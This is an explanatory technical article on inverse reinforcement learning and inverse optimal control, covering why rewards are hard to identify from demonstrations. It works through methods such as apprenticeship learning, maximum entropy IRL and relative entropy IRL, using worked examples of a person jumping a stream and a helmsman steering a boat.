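# Inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning with unknown dynamics: what can be recovered from demonstrations

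## What does it mean to recover a cost from someone's behaviour?

Inverse optimal control is the problem of working out what a person is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. That name comes from control theory, and machine learning researchers call the same problem inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. In both fields, the answer is a number for every situation the person might end up in. The number is called a reward if the person wants a large total and a cost if they want a small one, so a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Researchers have used IRL to learn how taxi drivers choose routes and to teach a robot a game of skill, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that machines might learn human values in much the same way.

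Inferring a reward from someone's behaviour requires some knowledge of what their actions lead to. Someone who walks onto a frozen pond may be reckless, or may know that the ice is thick. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next situation from the current one and the action taken. Classical IRL methods require the dynamics to be known, but often they aren't. It is then hard to say how much of the reward can be recovered, partly because the reward is hard to determine even when the dynamics are known.

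### A person at a stream

A person can cross a stream by walking to a bridge some distance away, which always works, or by jumping, which lands them on the far bank with probability p and in the water otherwise. An observer watches many crossings and sees the person jump 88% of the time.

Most of the literature describes such a situation as a Markov decision process, which has states and actions. The states here are the near bank and three possible outcomes: across by the bridge (A), across by a clean jump (G), and in the water (D). The actions are walking round and jumping. The dynamics, written T(s'|s,a), give the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. Here walking leads to A with probability 1, and jumping leads to G with probability p and to D with probability 1 − p. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives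 the probability of each action in each state, and this person's policy is to jump with probability 0.88. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, such as near bank, jump, water.

The reward is 0 for A, −1 for D, and r for a clean jump. In longer problems, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. The stream example involves only one decision, so it doesn't need γ.

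The forward problem is to find the best policy when both the reward and the dynamics are known. If p is 0.75 and r is 3, a jump is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 = 2 on average and the bridge is worth 0, so the best policy is to jump every time. In the inverse problem, a learner (the algorithm) is given the behaviour of a demonstrator (the person) and has to find r. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, observe that the forward problem is well defined, while the inverse problem has been posed in several ways. Some people want to know the demonstrator's actual costs, as a neuroscientist studying arm movements might, while others only want a controller that behaves as the demonstrator does. On their reading, much of the IRL literature has sought the controller and never really tried to recover the cost.

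The usual reason to recover the reward rather than copy the behaviour is that the reward can transfer to new conditions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a small change in how noisy the world is, which can make a copied policy useless while the reward still applies. Suppose rain swells the stream and p drops to 0.1. A copy of the old policy still jumps 88% of the time. A learner that knows r = 3 can work out that a jump is now worth 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, and take the bridge. But this only works if the learner has found the person's own reward, and not one of the many others that fit the same record.

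### From Kalman to apprenticeship learning

The question began in control engineering. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, took as given a machine's equations and a control law, meaning a fixed rule that sets the controls from the machine's measured state. He asked for all the performance criteria under which that law would be the best possible, and gave a complete analysis for linear systems with constant coefficients, quadratic costs and a single control variable. Dvijotham and Todorov point out that the line of work that grew from this used no data.

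Russell introduced data to the problem in 1998. In his version, the task was to determine the reward that an agent was optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it could sense, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's own body. He had in mind, among other things, computational models of how people and animals behave. The model of the environment is the dynamics, so knowing the dynamics was part of the problem statement from the start.

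*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and gives three algorithms. Two need the demonstrator's complete policy, and the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. When no model is available, Ng and Russell proposed estimating a policy's value from sampled runs. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this as an important first step but not a very practical one.

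What Ng and Russell found in that set of rewards has occupied the field ever since.

### Why the answer is not unique

If a reward is the same everywhere, such as zero, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) note this problem with constant rewards in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Neither more data nor perfect knowledge of the dynamics can rule these rewards out.

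Even after constant rewards are excluded, many different rewards can still explain the same behaviour. If the person at the stream jumps every time and never errs, and p is known to be 0.75, we can infer only that a jump is worth at least as much as the bridge, so 0.75r − 0.25 ≥ 0, or r ≥ 1/3. Observing more jumps would not narrow this range. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the remaining rewards, preferring the one that creates the largest gap in value between the observed policy and its alternatives. They also had to cap the reward, since otherwise the gap could grow without limit, and they could add a penalty that favours rewards with few non-zero entries. At the stream, unless that penalty is heavy, the heuristic sets r to the cap, which is a value the researcher chose.

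Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) separate reward differences that can never change the best policy, such as a change of scale or an added "potential shaping" term, from those that do change it, but perhaps only in states the demonstrations never reached. The second kind is dangerous because the learned reward can fit every demonstration and still lead to behaviour the person would hate once circumstances change.

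Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to live with the ambiguity. They describe each state by features, which are measured properties such as (in their driving example) whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, and they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these: R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and w the unknown weights. The expected total reward of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where

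μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)]

is the policy's discounted feature count, averaged over many runs. The weights have come outside the average. So if the learner finds a policy with the same μ as the demonstrator, it earns the same reward as the demonstrator, whatever w may be.

The stream example has two useful features, "clean jump" and "in the water", with reward weights r and −1. If p = 0.75 and the person jumps on 88% of crossings, these features average 0.66 and 0.22 per crossing. Any policy with the same feature averages has an average reward of 0.66r − 0.22, which equals the person's whatever the value of r.

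Abbeel and Ng prove a version of this that tolerates error. If the two feature counts lie within a distance ε of each other, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the rewards differ by at most ε. With k features, it is enough to watch

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations to come within ε of the demonstrator's performance with probability 1 − δ. The number of states does not appear in the formula, which is good news in large problems. If the true reward depends on something the features leave out, performance degrades in proportion to what is missing.

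This is a sound theory of imitation, but it does not recover a reward, and Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm is not guaranteed to find the true one. The guarantee also does not hold once the stream floods, because the algorithm matches feature counts produced under the old value of p.

### Imperfect behaviour as evidence

The person at the stream sometimes jumps and sometimes walks. A person who never errs would do this only if walking seemed exactly as good as jumping, which at p = 0.75 would make r equal to 1/3. We would infer the same r if the person jumped 60% of the time or 99%, so the proportion of jumps would carry no information about r.

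The solution is to assume that people choose noisily, and that they make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little. In the most common version, the probability of an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the expected total reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. For two actions, the logarithm of the odds then equals the difference in value. The person jumps with probability 0.88, so the logarithm of the odds is ln(0.88/0.12), or very nearly 2. Therefore pr − (1 − p) = 2, which gives r = (3 − p)/p. If p is 0.75, r is 3.

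The demonstrator's mistaken walks to the bridge let us replace the inequality with a number, so a demonstrator who made no mistakes would have been less informative. Gleave and Toyer add a practical advantage of such a model. It gives any set of demonstrations a nonzero probability, so a single mistake does not rule out every sensible reward. This matters with human demonstrators, who make many mistakes.

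The rule assumes that reward is measured in units of the person's own noise. If every reward at the stream is doubled, a strict optimiser behaves as before, but the noisy chooser jumps about 98% of the time instead of 88%. The same record can therefore come from a careless person with strong preferences or a careful person with weak ones. The rule also treats mistakes as random. If a person misjudges the width of the stream in the same direction every day, the mistake is systematic, and anyone using the rule will mistake it for a preference.

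Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to whole trajectories. Their starting point was a gap in feature matching: many different distributions over trajectories have the same feature counts, and some of them favour particular paths for no reason that the data supply. They chose the distribution with the greatest entropy, which is to say the least committed one that still matches the demonstrator's counts. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is

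P(τ) = e^{R(τ)} / Z

where τ is a trajectory, R(τ) is its total reward and Z, the partition function, is the sum of e^{R(τ)} over all possible trajectories, a sum that is out of reach without the dynamics. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more likely. For random outcomes Ziebart and colleagues multiply each trajectory's weight by the probability of the transitions in it, which they present as an approximation for worlds where chance has little effect on behaviour.

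If the jump at the stream never fails, there are two trajectories, with weights 1 and e^r, and the maximum entropy model gives r = 2, as does the action-by-action rule. In general the two give different results, even when every action has a certain outcome. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes between two places, two of which begin with the same turn. The action-by-action rule gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

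They tested it on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS traces covered more than 100,000 miles. The model was trained on a fifth of the usable trips. On the rest, its predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action rule and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The difference between the two noisy models is small, though statistically significant, and the larger gain comes from learning what drivers care about besides time. The setting also suited the method unusually well, because a road map describes the dynamics completely. Its more than 300,000 road segments are the states, and the road each turn leads to is known.

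### Three ways for the dynamics to be unknown

Most problems don't come with a model of the system's dynamics. Boularias and colleagues call it a strong assumption that such a model is available beforehand, or that a learner can build an accurate one from the demonstrations. "Unknown dynamics" covers at least three different situations, and each needs a different solution.

With sample access, the learner has no formula for the dynamics but can run the system and observe what happens. In the stream example, this would mean sending a robot of the person's build over the water a few thousand times and recording how often it falls in. Boularias and colleagues studied the children's toy in which a player swings a ball on a string up into a cup. They considered the ball's motion impossible to model accurately, but it is easy to swing the cup again and see where the ball goes. The learner can therefore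 use sampled runs in place of the formula, weighting them to correct for how it drew them.

The problem is harder when the learner has only recorded data. A researcher with old hospital records, for example, cannot go back and try another treatment on the same patients. If the record of the stream lists outcomes, and 100 crossings include 66 clean jumps and 22 soakings, the learner can estimate p at about 0.75 and carry on as before. If the person always took the bridge, the record contains no jumps, so the learner cannot estimate p from it. The learner has to estimate the dynamics from the recordings and be cautious where the data are sparse, and they are sparsest around the actions the demonstrator avoided.

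The learner may also know the dynamics perfectly when the demonstrator does not. People act on their internal dynamics, which are their own beliefs about what their actions will do, and these may be false. Suppose the true p is 0.5, but the person believes that the jump never fails and chooses according to r = 2. A learner that has measured p correctly puts 0.5 into the formula and gets r = 5, two and a half times the value the person actually places on a clean jump. More samples of the stream only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. To correct the error, the learner has to account for the person's belief, which it can't infer from choices at this stream alone, because jumping 88% of the time fits a belief of 1 with a reward of 2, a belief of 0.75 with a reward of 3, and a belief of 0.5 with a reward of 5 equally well. Telling these apart requires other evidence, such as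 the person's choices in other places where the same belief or the same reward applies, or their answer when asked how likely the jump is to succeed.

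## Why do the classical methods need to know the dynamics?

The classical methods need the dynamics for both computation and interpretation. They can test a candidate reward against the demonstrations only by working out the behaviour it would produce, which depends on the dynamics. They also need the dynamics to interpret the demonstrations, because the same behaviour is evidence for different rewards depending on what the actions lead to. These needs are easy to confuse because a formula for T(s'|s,a) meets both. But a learner that solves the computational problem by running the system and observing the results can still infer the wrong reward.

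### Solving the forward problem at every step

Apprenticeship learning, the method of Abbeel and Ng that matches the demonstrator's feature counts, follows the usual pattern. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature counts. It then finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection and repeats. It stops when no weights of limited size give the demonstrator a lead of more than ε. Every round contains a complete forward problem. For k features, Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows no faster than

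(k / ((1 − γ)²ε²)) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

At the stream, with p = 0.75, one round is enough if the algorithm starts with a policy of always walking, which produces no clean jumps and no soakings. The demonstrator averages 0.66 clean jumps and 0.22 soakings per crossing, so the weights that favour the demonstrator most are in the ratio 3 to 1, both positive. The best policy for those weights is to jump every time, which gives counts of 0.75 and 0.25. A mixture that jumps 88% of the time and walks otherwise has exactly the demonstrator's counts, so the algorithm stops. It has found the right behaviour, although the only reward it proposed gives falling in the water a positive weight. The algorithm needed the dynamics to calculate the counts of 0.75 and 0.25 for jumping every time.

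Abbeel and Ng leave open how the learner solves the forward problem, and they let it estimate feature counts from simulated runs. A learner that can sample from the dynamics could therefore in principle find each policy by trial and error, without a formula for them. But it would have to repeat this for every new guess at the weights, which is slow in a simulator and usually infeasible on a real robot. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) describes early IRL algorithms as requiring perfect knowledge of the dynamics and an efficient offline solver, which slightly overstates what they need in principle but is about right in practice.

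Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, look for a reward under which the demonstrated policy beats every alternative, with a larger margin required over alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. There are too many alternatives to check one by one, so the algorithm finds the strongest competitor, which is the best policy under the current reward plus a bonus for departing from the demonstration. It then compares how often this competitor and the demonstrator take each action in each state, and shifts the reward weights in the demonstrator's favour. Finding the competitor means solving a Markov decision process, so each iteration again includes the forward problem and needs the transition probabilities. Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on route planning for outdoor robots. They divided the map into cells and defined each action as a move to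 one of the eight neighbouring cells, so they knew the dynamics by construction.

Dvijotham and Todorov thought methods with such a loop were unlikely to scale to interesting physical systems. They gave the example of aerobatic helicopter flight. By their account, Abbeel and his colleagues tried apprenticeship learning on it, eventually gave up, and recorded reference trajectories from human pilots instead.

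### The loop in maximum entropy IRL

In the maximum entropy model, a trajectory has probability e^{R(τ)}/Z. When each action has only one possible outcome, T does not appear in this formula, but Z still depends on the dynamics because it sums over only the trajectories that are possible. If it included impossible ones, the model would assign some probability to crossings in which the person walks on water.

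To fit the model, the learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. It climbs towards them by following the gradient of the log-likelihood, which Ziebart and colleagues show to be a difference between two sets of feature counts:

gradient = (demonstrator's average counts) − Σ_s D(s) φ(s)

Here D(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the model. If the demonstrator makes more clean jumps than the model predicts, the weight on clean jumps goes up. When the counts match, the gradient is zero and the learner stops.

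The hard part is computing D(s). Two choices at each of 50 steps give about 10^15 trajectories, too many to list. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the end and then forwards from the start.

The backward pass begins by setting Z(s) = 1 for every state. It then repeatedly computes

Z(s,a) = Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,a) e^{R(s)} Z(s') and Z(s) = Σ_a Z(s,a).

Each repetition extends the trajectories by one step, and the algorithm stops at a long fixed horizon. The model's probability of taking action a in state s is then Z(s,a)/Z(s).

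The forward pass uses these probabilities to work out where the model's trajectories go. Starting from the known starting state, it computes

D_{t+1}(s') = Σ_s Σ_a D_t(s) P(a|s) T(s'|s,a).

Summing D_t(s) over all time steps gives D(s). The learner compares the resulting feature counts with the demonstrator's, adjusts the weights and starts another backward pass.

In the stream example with p = 0.75, suppose the reward for a soaking is fixed at −1 and the learner starts with r = 0. The backward pass gives walking a value of 1 and jumping a value of 0.75e^0 + 0.25e^{−1}, or about 0.84, so the model jumps with probability 0.84/1.84 ≈ 0.46. The forward pass multiplies this by 0.75 and predicts 0.34 clean jumps per crossing. The demonstrator makes 0.66, so the learner raises r and repeats both passes until the prediction matches. Each round uses p twice, in the backward pass to value a jump and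 in the forward pass to work out where the jumps land.

The loop ends with r somewhat below the 3 we found earlier, because the backward pass averages e^{reward} over the outcomes, whereas our earlier calculation averaged the reward itself. Gleave and Toyer describe a later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, that averages the reward. It still needs T, and it solves for the model's policy exactly before each small change to the reward.

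Both passes visit every state, which is manageable for a road network, although even there Ziebart and colleagues saved time by considering only a fixed class of reasonably good routes. Physical systems are much harder to handle because the work grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, as Levine and Koltun (2012) point out in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*. Their simulated robot arm has an angle and a velocity for each link. If we divided each of these into ten values, a four-link arm would have 10^8 states, and every extra link would multiply that number by 100.

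### Methods that avoid the forward problem

Because the inner loop takes so much computation, several groups looked for methods without it. One approach uses conditions that all optimal behaviour must satisfy. If a path has the lowest possible cost, no small change to the actions can lower the cost, so the derivative of the total cost with respect to each action must be zero. Conditions like this are called first-order conditions. The learner can look for the cost that comes closest to satisfying them along the recorded path, without computing any other path.

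Suppose the next state is f(x_t, u_t), where x_t is the state and u_t the action, and each step costs c(x_t, u_t). The conditions are

∇_u c + λ_{t+1} ∇_u f = 0 and ∇_x c + λ_{t+1} ∇_x f = λ_t,

where λ_t measures how much the remaining cost would rise if something pushed the state slightly at time t. The first equation balances the immediate cost of changing an action against its effect on later costs. To know that effect, the learner has to know how the action moves the next state, which is ∇_u f, a derivative of the dynamics.

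Puydupin-Jamin, Johnson and Bretl (2012), in *A Convex Approach to Inverse Optimal Control*, use conditions of this kind for costs that are weighted sums of known terms. The unknown weights and the λs then enter the equations linearly, so an ordinary least-squares calculation finds the values that violate the conditions least. (Setting them all to zero would satisfy the conditions perfectly, so the researcher has to fix the scale, for example by setting one weight to 1.)

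Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues applied this to human walking, modelling a walker as a unicycle, which can only move in the direction it faces. The cost was c times the square of the forward speed plus the square of the turning rate, with c unknown. When they simulated paths with c = 3.7, their method recovered the right value even from noisy measurements, in about 0.03 seconds. They then tested it on motion-capture recordings of people walking across a gymnasium. The predicted path did not quite fit the recorded one, which they attributed to the limitations of the unicycle model.

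They may well be right, but a poor fit could also mean that walkers care about something other than speed and turning. The earlier walking models they cite used more complicated dynamics, and one also used a more complicated cost. When both the dynamics and the cost are uncertain, a learner has no simple way to tell which one to change.

In *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl extended the idea to continuous time and compared it with three methods that solve the forward problem repeatedly, including those of Abbeel and Ng and of Ratliff and colleagues. In simulations, their method took less computation than the others. It also recovered the true cost function better when the system was perturbed slightly, and about as well when the perturbation was large. But their equations contain the same derivatives of f, evaluated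 along the recorded path.

Levine and Koltun keep the maximum entropy model but replace Z with an approximation. They treat the distribution over action sequences as a Gaussian centred near the demonstration, which turns the log-likelihood into

½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

Here g is the slope of the total reward with respect to the actions, H is its curvature, and d is the number of action variables. The formula favours rewards that put the demonstration at the top of a sharp peak, where the slope is close to zero and the reward falls steeply on every side. The demonstration therefore only needs to be better than small variations on it. A driver who takes every corner well but has chosen a slow route can still be a useful example.

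An action can change the reward directly, and it can also do so by changing the states that follow. The slope therefore has two parts:

g = ∂r/∂u + (∂x/∂u)ᵀ ∂r/∂x

The learner builds ∂x/∂u from the derivatives of the dynamics at each step. These derivatives are much easier to obtain than a full model because the learner needs them only near the recorded paths, while the maximum entropy loop needs T everywhere. However, the method assumes that the dynamics are deterministic.

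Dvijotham and Todorov avoided the forward problem differently, by learning the value function v(s), the total cost the demonstrator can expect from state s onwards. In their class of problems, a controller pays for pushing the system away from its passive dynamics p₀(s'|s), which describe how it moves when nobody controls it. Where an episode ends at a goal, the cost q(s) of each state then follows from an explicit formula:

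q(s) = v(s) + log Σ_{s'} p₀(s'|s) e^{−v(s')}

On small grid worlds, this gave the same result as maximum entropy IRL about 20 times faster. The formula still contains p₀, which Dvijotham and Todorov assume is known, though they suggest future work might try to learn it too.

### The same behaviour under different dynamics

Even if a computer could solve any forward problem instantly, we couldn't use it to work out what the person at the stream wants without giving it p.

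As we found earlier, the person's choices imply that a jump is worth 2 more than the bridge on average, so r = (3 − p)/p. This gives r = 2.33 if p = 0.9, r = 5 if p = 0.5, and r = 29 if p = 0.1. Someone who usually jumps must therefore want a clean jump much more if nine attempts in ten end in the water than if nearly all succeed.

From the choices, we can infer only that the gap in expected reward is 2. To turn that into a reward for landing cleanly, we have to know how often the person lands. Longer problems have the same structure. In *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation*, Monfort, Liu and Ziebart model the probability of an action as e^{Q−V}, where Q includes an average over the possible next states and V makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can infer differences in Q from behaviour, but we need the dynamics to work out which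 rewards could have produced them.

An error in p matters more when p is small. Measuring p as 0.88 when it is really 0.9 raises our estimate of r from 2.33 to 2.41, but measuring it as 0.08 when it is really 0.1 raises the estimate from 29 to 36.5. Rewards for rare outcomes are therefore especially hard to estimate, even with a good model.

We may not notice the mistake at the stream where we made it. If p is really 0.9 but we believe it is 0.5, we infer r = 5, and our model still correctly predicts that the person jumps 88% of the time. Now suppose we use that reward at a second stream, where we know jumps succeed 20% of the time. With r = 5, a jump is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 = 0.2, so we tell the person to jump. With the true r of 2.33, it is worth about −0.33, and the person would prefer the bridge.

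### A helmsman with no noise

This ambiguity can arise even when the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and the cost has only one unknown number, as in an example from linear control.

A helmsman is trying to keep a boat on a straight course. Let x be the boat's distance from the course and u the correction the helmsman makes. The next distance is

x' = ax + bu,

where a describes what happens to the error if the helmsman does nothing and b describes how strongly the boat responds. Each step costs qx² + u², so q says how much the helmsman minds being off course compared with the effort of steering. We observe that the corrections follow the rule u = −Kx, and we want to find q.

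The lowest total cost from position x onwards has the form hx² for some number h. It must satisfy

hx² = min over u of [qx² + u² + h(ax + bu)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u + bh(ax + bu) = 0. Since u = −Kx, the next state is (a − bK)x, and the condition becomes

K = bh(a − bK), or h = K / (b(a − bK)).

Putting u = −Kx back into the equation for the cost gives

h = q + K² + h(a − bK)².

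This is the Riccati equation for the problem, written in terms of the best gain K. From the previous condition, K² = bKh(a − bK), so the last two terms add up to ah(a − bK). That leaves q = h − ah(a − bK), and substituting for h gives

q = (K/b) · (1/(a − bK) − a).

The observed gain K appears in this formula alongside a and b. If a = 1, so that the error stays the same when the helmsman does nothing, and K = 0.5, we get:

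| Response b | Error left after one step | Inferred q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 1.00 |

If the boat responds three times as strongly, the same steering rule implies three times as much concern about the course, because a more responsive boat needs less steering. If b rose from 0.5 to 1.5, a helmsman with q = 0.33 would reduce the gain to about 0.38, so one who keeps it at 0.5 must care more about the error. As b approaches 2, the inferred q grows without limit, and at b = 2 no finite q makes the rule optimal. A badly wrong model of the boat can therefore make it seem that no cost of this form could explain sensible steering.

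We might hope that the record would reveal b, since it shows where the boat went as well as what the helmsman did. If we know that a = 1, it does. When half of the error remains after each step, b must be 1. But if we know neither a nor b, the record gives us only a − bK, the fraction of the error that remains. With K = 0.5 and half of the error remaining, all of these boats produce identical recordings:

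- a = 0.75 and b = 0.5, which implies q = 1.25
- a = 1 and b = 1, which implies q = 0.5
- a = 1.5 and b = 2, which implies q = 0.125

The inferred costs differ by a factor of ten even though we have seen every position and correction. This happens because the helmsman always makes the same correction for the same error, so we never see what a different correction would have done. If the corrections for a given error varied a little, we could separate the effect of steering from the boat's own drift and estimate both a and b.

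### Getting the dynamics from somewhere else

Sometimes an assumption supplies the dynamics. Monfort and colleagues wanted to predict people's hand movements from depth-camera recordings. They described the hand by its position, velocity and acceleration, and treated the person's action as a choice of velocity, so that each new position followed from the last by a linear rule. This gave them usable dynamics without a model of the arm. However, the cost they recovered is on the hand's motion, and little can be learned from it about the muscular effort behind that motion.

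Sampling is more general. Finn and colleagues estimate Z by importance sampling, in which they run a robot and weight the trajectories it produces. They don't need a formula for the dynamics, because the trajectories record what the robot's actions lead to. They also don't need to solve the forward problem completely for each new cost.

That information can lead to the wrong reward if the learner samples dynamics other than the demonstrator's. Suppose we send a robot to the stream to find out how often a jump succeeds, but its legs are shorter than the person's. The robot succeeds half the time, while the person succeeds three times in four. The samples are accurate for the robot, but if the learner uses them to explain why the person jumps 88% of the time, it infers r = 5 instead of 3.

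## How does relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning work without a model?

Relative entropy IRL, which Boularias and colleagues built on maximum entropy IRL, replaces the formula for the dynamics with a set of trial runs. The learner controls the system with a policy of its own choosing and records what happens. It then reweights the recordings to predict what someone with a given reward would do. As long as the trial runs and the predicted behaviour are subject to the same dynamics, the dynamics affect both in the same way and cancel out of the calculation.

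### Staying close to a baseline policy

The method starts from a baseline policy, which might simply choose actions at random. Running this policy in the real system would produce each trajectory τ with some probability Q(τ). The learner looks for a distribution P that reproduces the demonstrator's feature counts and otherwise stays as close to Q as possible. It measures closeness by the relative entropy, also called the KL divergence:

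Σ_τ P(τ) ln(P(τ)/Q(τ))

This is zero when P and Q are identical, and it grows as P favours trajectories that are rare under Q.

Let f_i(τ) be the discounted total of feature i along a trajectory, and let f̂_i be its average over the demonstrations. A few demonstrations give only a rough estimate of the person's true average, so the learner allows a tolerance ε_i:

|Σ_τ P(τ) f_i(τ) − f̂_i| ≤ ε_i

Boularias and colleagues take ε_i from Hoeffding's bound, which limits how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true average. The bound is conservative. With 10 demonstrations of 40 steps, γ = 0.99, and a feature that is either 0 or 1 at each step, the tolerance at 95% confidence is about 13 on a total that cannot exceed 34.

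To solve the problem, we attach a multiplier θ_i to each feature constraint and another, η, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

ln(P(τ)/Q(τ)) + 1 − θ·f(τ) + η = 0,

where θ·f(τ) is the sum of θ_i f_i(τ) over all features. Solving for P(τ), and choosing η so that the probabilities add up to 1, we get

P(τ) = Q(τ) e^{θ·f(τ)} / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_τ Q(τ) e^{θ·f(τ)}.

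The multipliers have become reward weights, and θ·f(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory. To find the weights, the learner climbs a function with a single peak, whose slope is

f̂_i − Σ_τ P(τ) f_i(τ) − ε_i sign(θ_i).

The first two terms, the demonstrator's feature count minus the predicted count, are the gradient from maximum entropy IRL. The third pulls every weight towards zero, so a feature's weight stays at zero if its predicted count is already within ε_i of the demonstrator's.

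The recovered weights depend on the baseline policy. Suppose the jump at the stream never fails and the person jumps 88% of the time. If the baseline jumps 50% of the time, the odds of jumping rise from 1 under the baseline to 7.33 for the person, so e^θ = 7.33 and θ is about 2, as in the maximum entropy model. If the baseline also jumps 88% of the time, θ is 0. If it jumps 95% of the time, θ is about −0.95, and the person seems to dislike jumping. The weights describe how the person differs from the baseline, so they are a reward in the ordinary sense only if the baseline doesn't favor any option.

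Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) show in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum entropy IRL solves the same problem as relative entropy IRL, but with a reference distribution that contains the dynamics and no baseline policy. The two methods coincide if the baseline policy chooses uniformly among the actions and all trajectories have the same length.

### How the dynamics cancel

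The slope contains an average over P, which depends on Q, and Q depends on the unknown dynamics. Boularias and colleagues deal with this by splitting Q into two factors, Q(τ) = D(τ)U(τ). The dynamics part is

D(τ) = d₀(s₁) Π_t T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),

where d₀ gives the probability of each starting state. The action part U(τ) is the product of the probabilities with which the baseline policy chooses each action in the trajectory.

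The learner now runs the system with a sampling policy π, which may or may not be the baseline. A trajectory turns up with probability D(τ)π(τ), where π(τ) is the product of the sampling policy's action probabilities. These are samples from the wrong distribution, since the learner wants an average under P. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample by its probability under P divided by its probability of being sampled:

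P(τ) / (D(τ)π(τ)) = D(τ)U(τ)e^{θ·f(τ)} / (Z(θ)D(τ)π(τ)) = (U(τ)/π(τ)) · e^{θ·f(τ)} / Z(θ)

D(τ) cancels. Z(θ) is the same for every trajectory, so it disappears too when the learner divides by the sum of the weights. With w_j = (U(τ_j)/π(τ_j)) e^{θ·f(τ_j)} for sample j, the predicted feature count is

Σ_j w_j f_i(τ_j) / Σ_j w_j.

The learner can calculate all of this because it chose both policies and can measure the features of each recorded trajectory. It still gets information about the dynamics from how often each kind of trajectory occurs in the sample. It never solves the forward problem while fitting the reward, and it can use the same trajectories for every value of θ because only the exponentials change.

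The cancellation fails if the samples come from a system with different dynamics. For the robot with shorter legs, clean jumps would need an extra weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 (the person's success rate divided by the robot's), and soakings an extra weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The learner can't calculate these weights without knowing both success rates. D also includes the probabilities of the starting states, so these must be the same in the trial runs as in the demonstrations.

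### One gradient step

Suppose there is one feature and the learner has made three trial runs with the baseline policy, so U/π = 1. The feature totals for the three runs were 0, 1 and 2.

| Feature total | Weight at θ = 1 | Share | Weight at θ = 3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9% | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 24% | 20.1 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 67% | 403.4 | 95% |

At θ = 1 the predicted average is

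(0 × 1 + 1 × 2.72 + 2 × 7.39) / (1 + 2.72 + 7.39) = 1.575.

If the demonstrator's average is 1.8 and we ignore the tolerance, the gradient is 1.8 − 1.575 = 0.225, so the learner raises θ. It repeats the calculation with new weights and the same three runs until the prediction reaches 1.8, at θ ≈ 1.72. With a tolerance of 0.1, it would stop when the prediction reached 1.7, at θ ≈ 1.34.

If the demonstrator's average were 2.1, no weighting of these runs could reproduce it, because the best of them scored 2. Without a tolerance, θ would keep rising for as long as the algorithm ran. Its positive sign would correctly show that the person likes the feature, but its size would not show how much.

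### When one sample dominates

The table also shows how importance sampling breaks down. At θ = 3, a single run has 95% of the weight, so the prediction depends almost entirely on what happened in that run. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. It falls from 1.96 at θ = 1 to 1.10 at θ = 3.

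Three runs are very few, but adding more helps less than we might expect. If the total rewards of the sampled runs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then N runs have an effective sample size of about N·e^{−σ²}. This is about 37% of N when σ is 1, but when σ is 3, ten thousand runs have an effective sample size of only about one. The variance σ² tends to grow in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of runs required can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Part II)*, Shkurti similarly warns that a single weight may dominate in high-dimensional problems.

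A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. If all three runs had scored 0, their weights would be equal and the effective sample size would be 3, but the learner would have no information about trajectories that score higher. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) identifies this as a source of very high variance in the estimate of Z, which becomes unreliable when the sampler misses low-cost trajectories.

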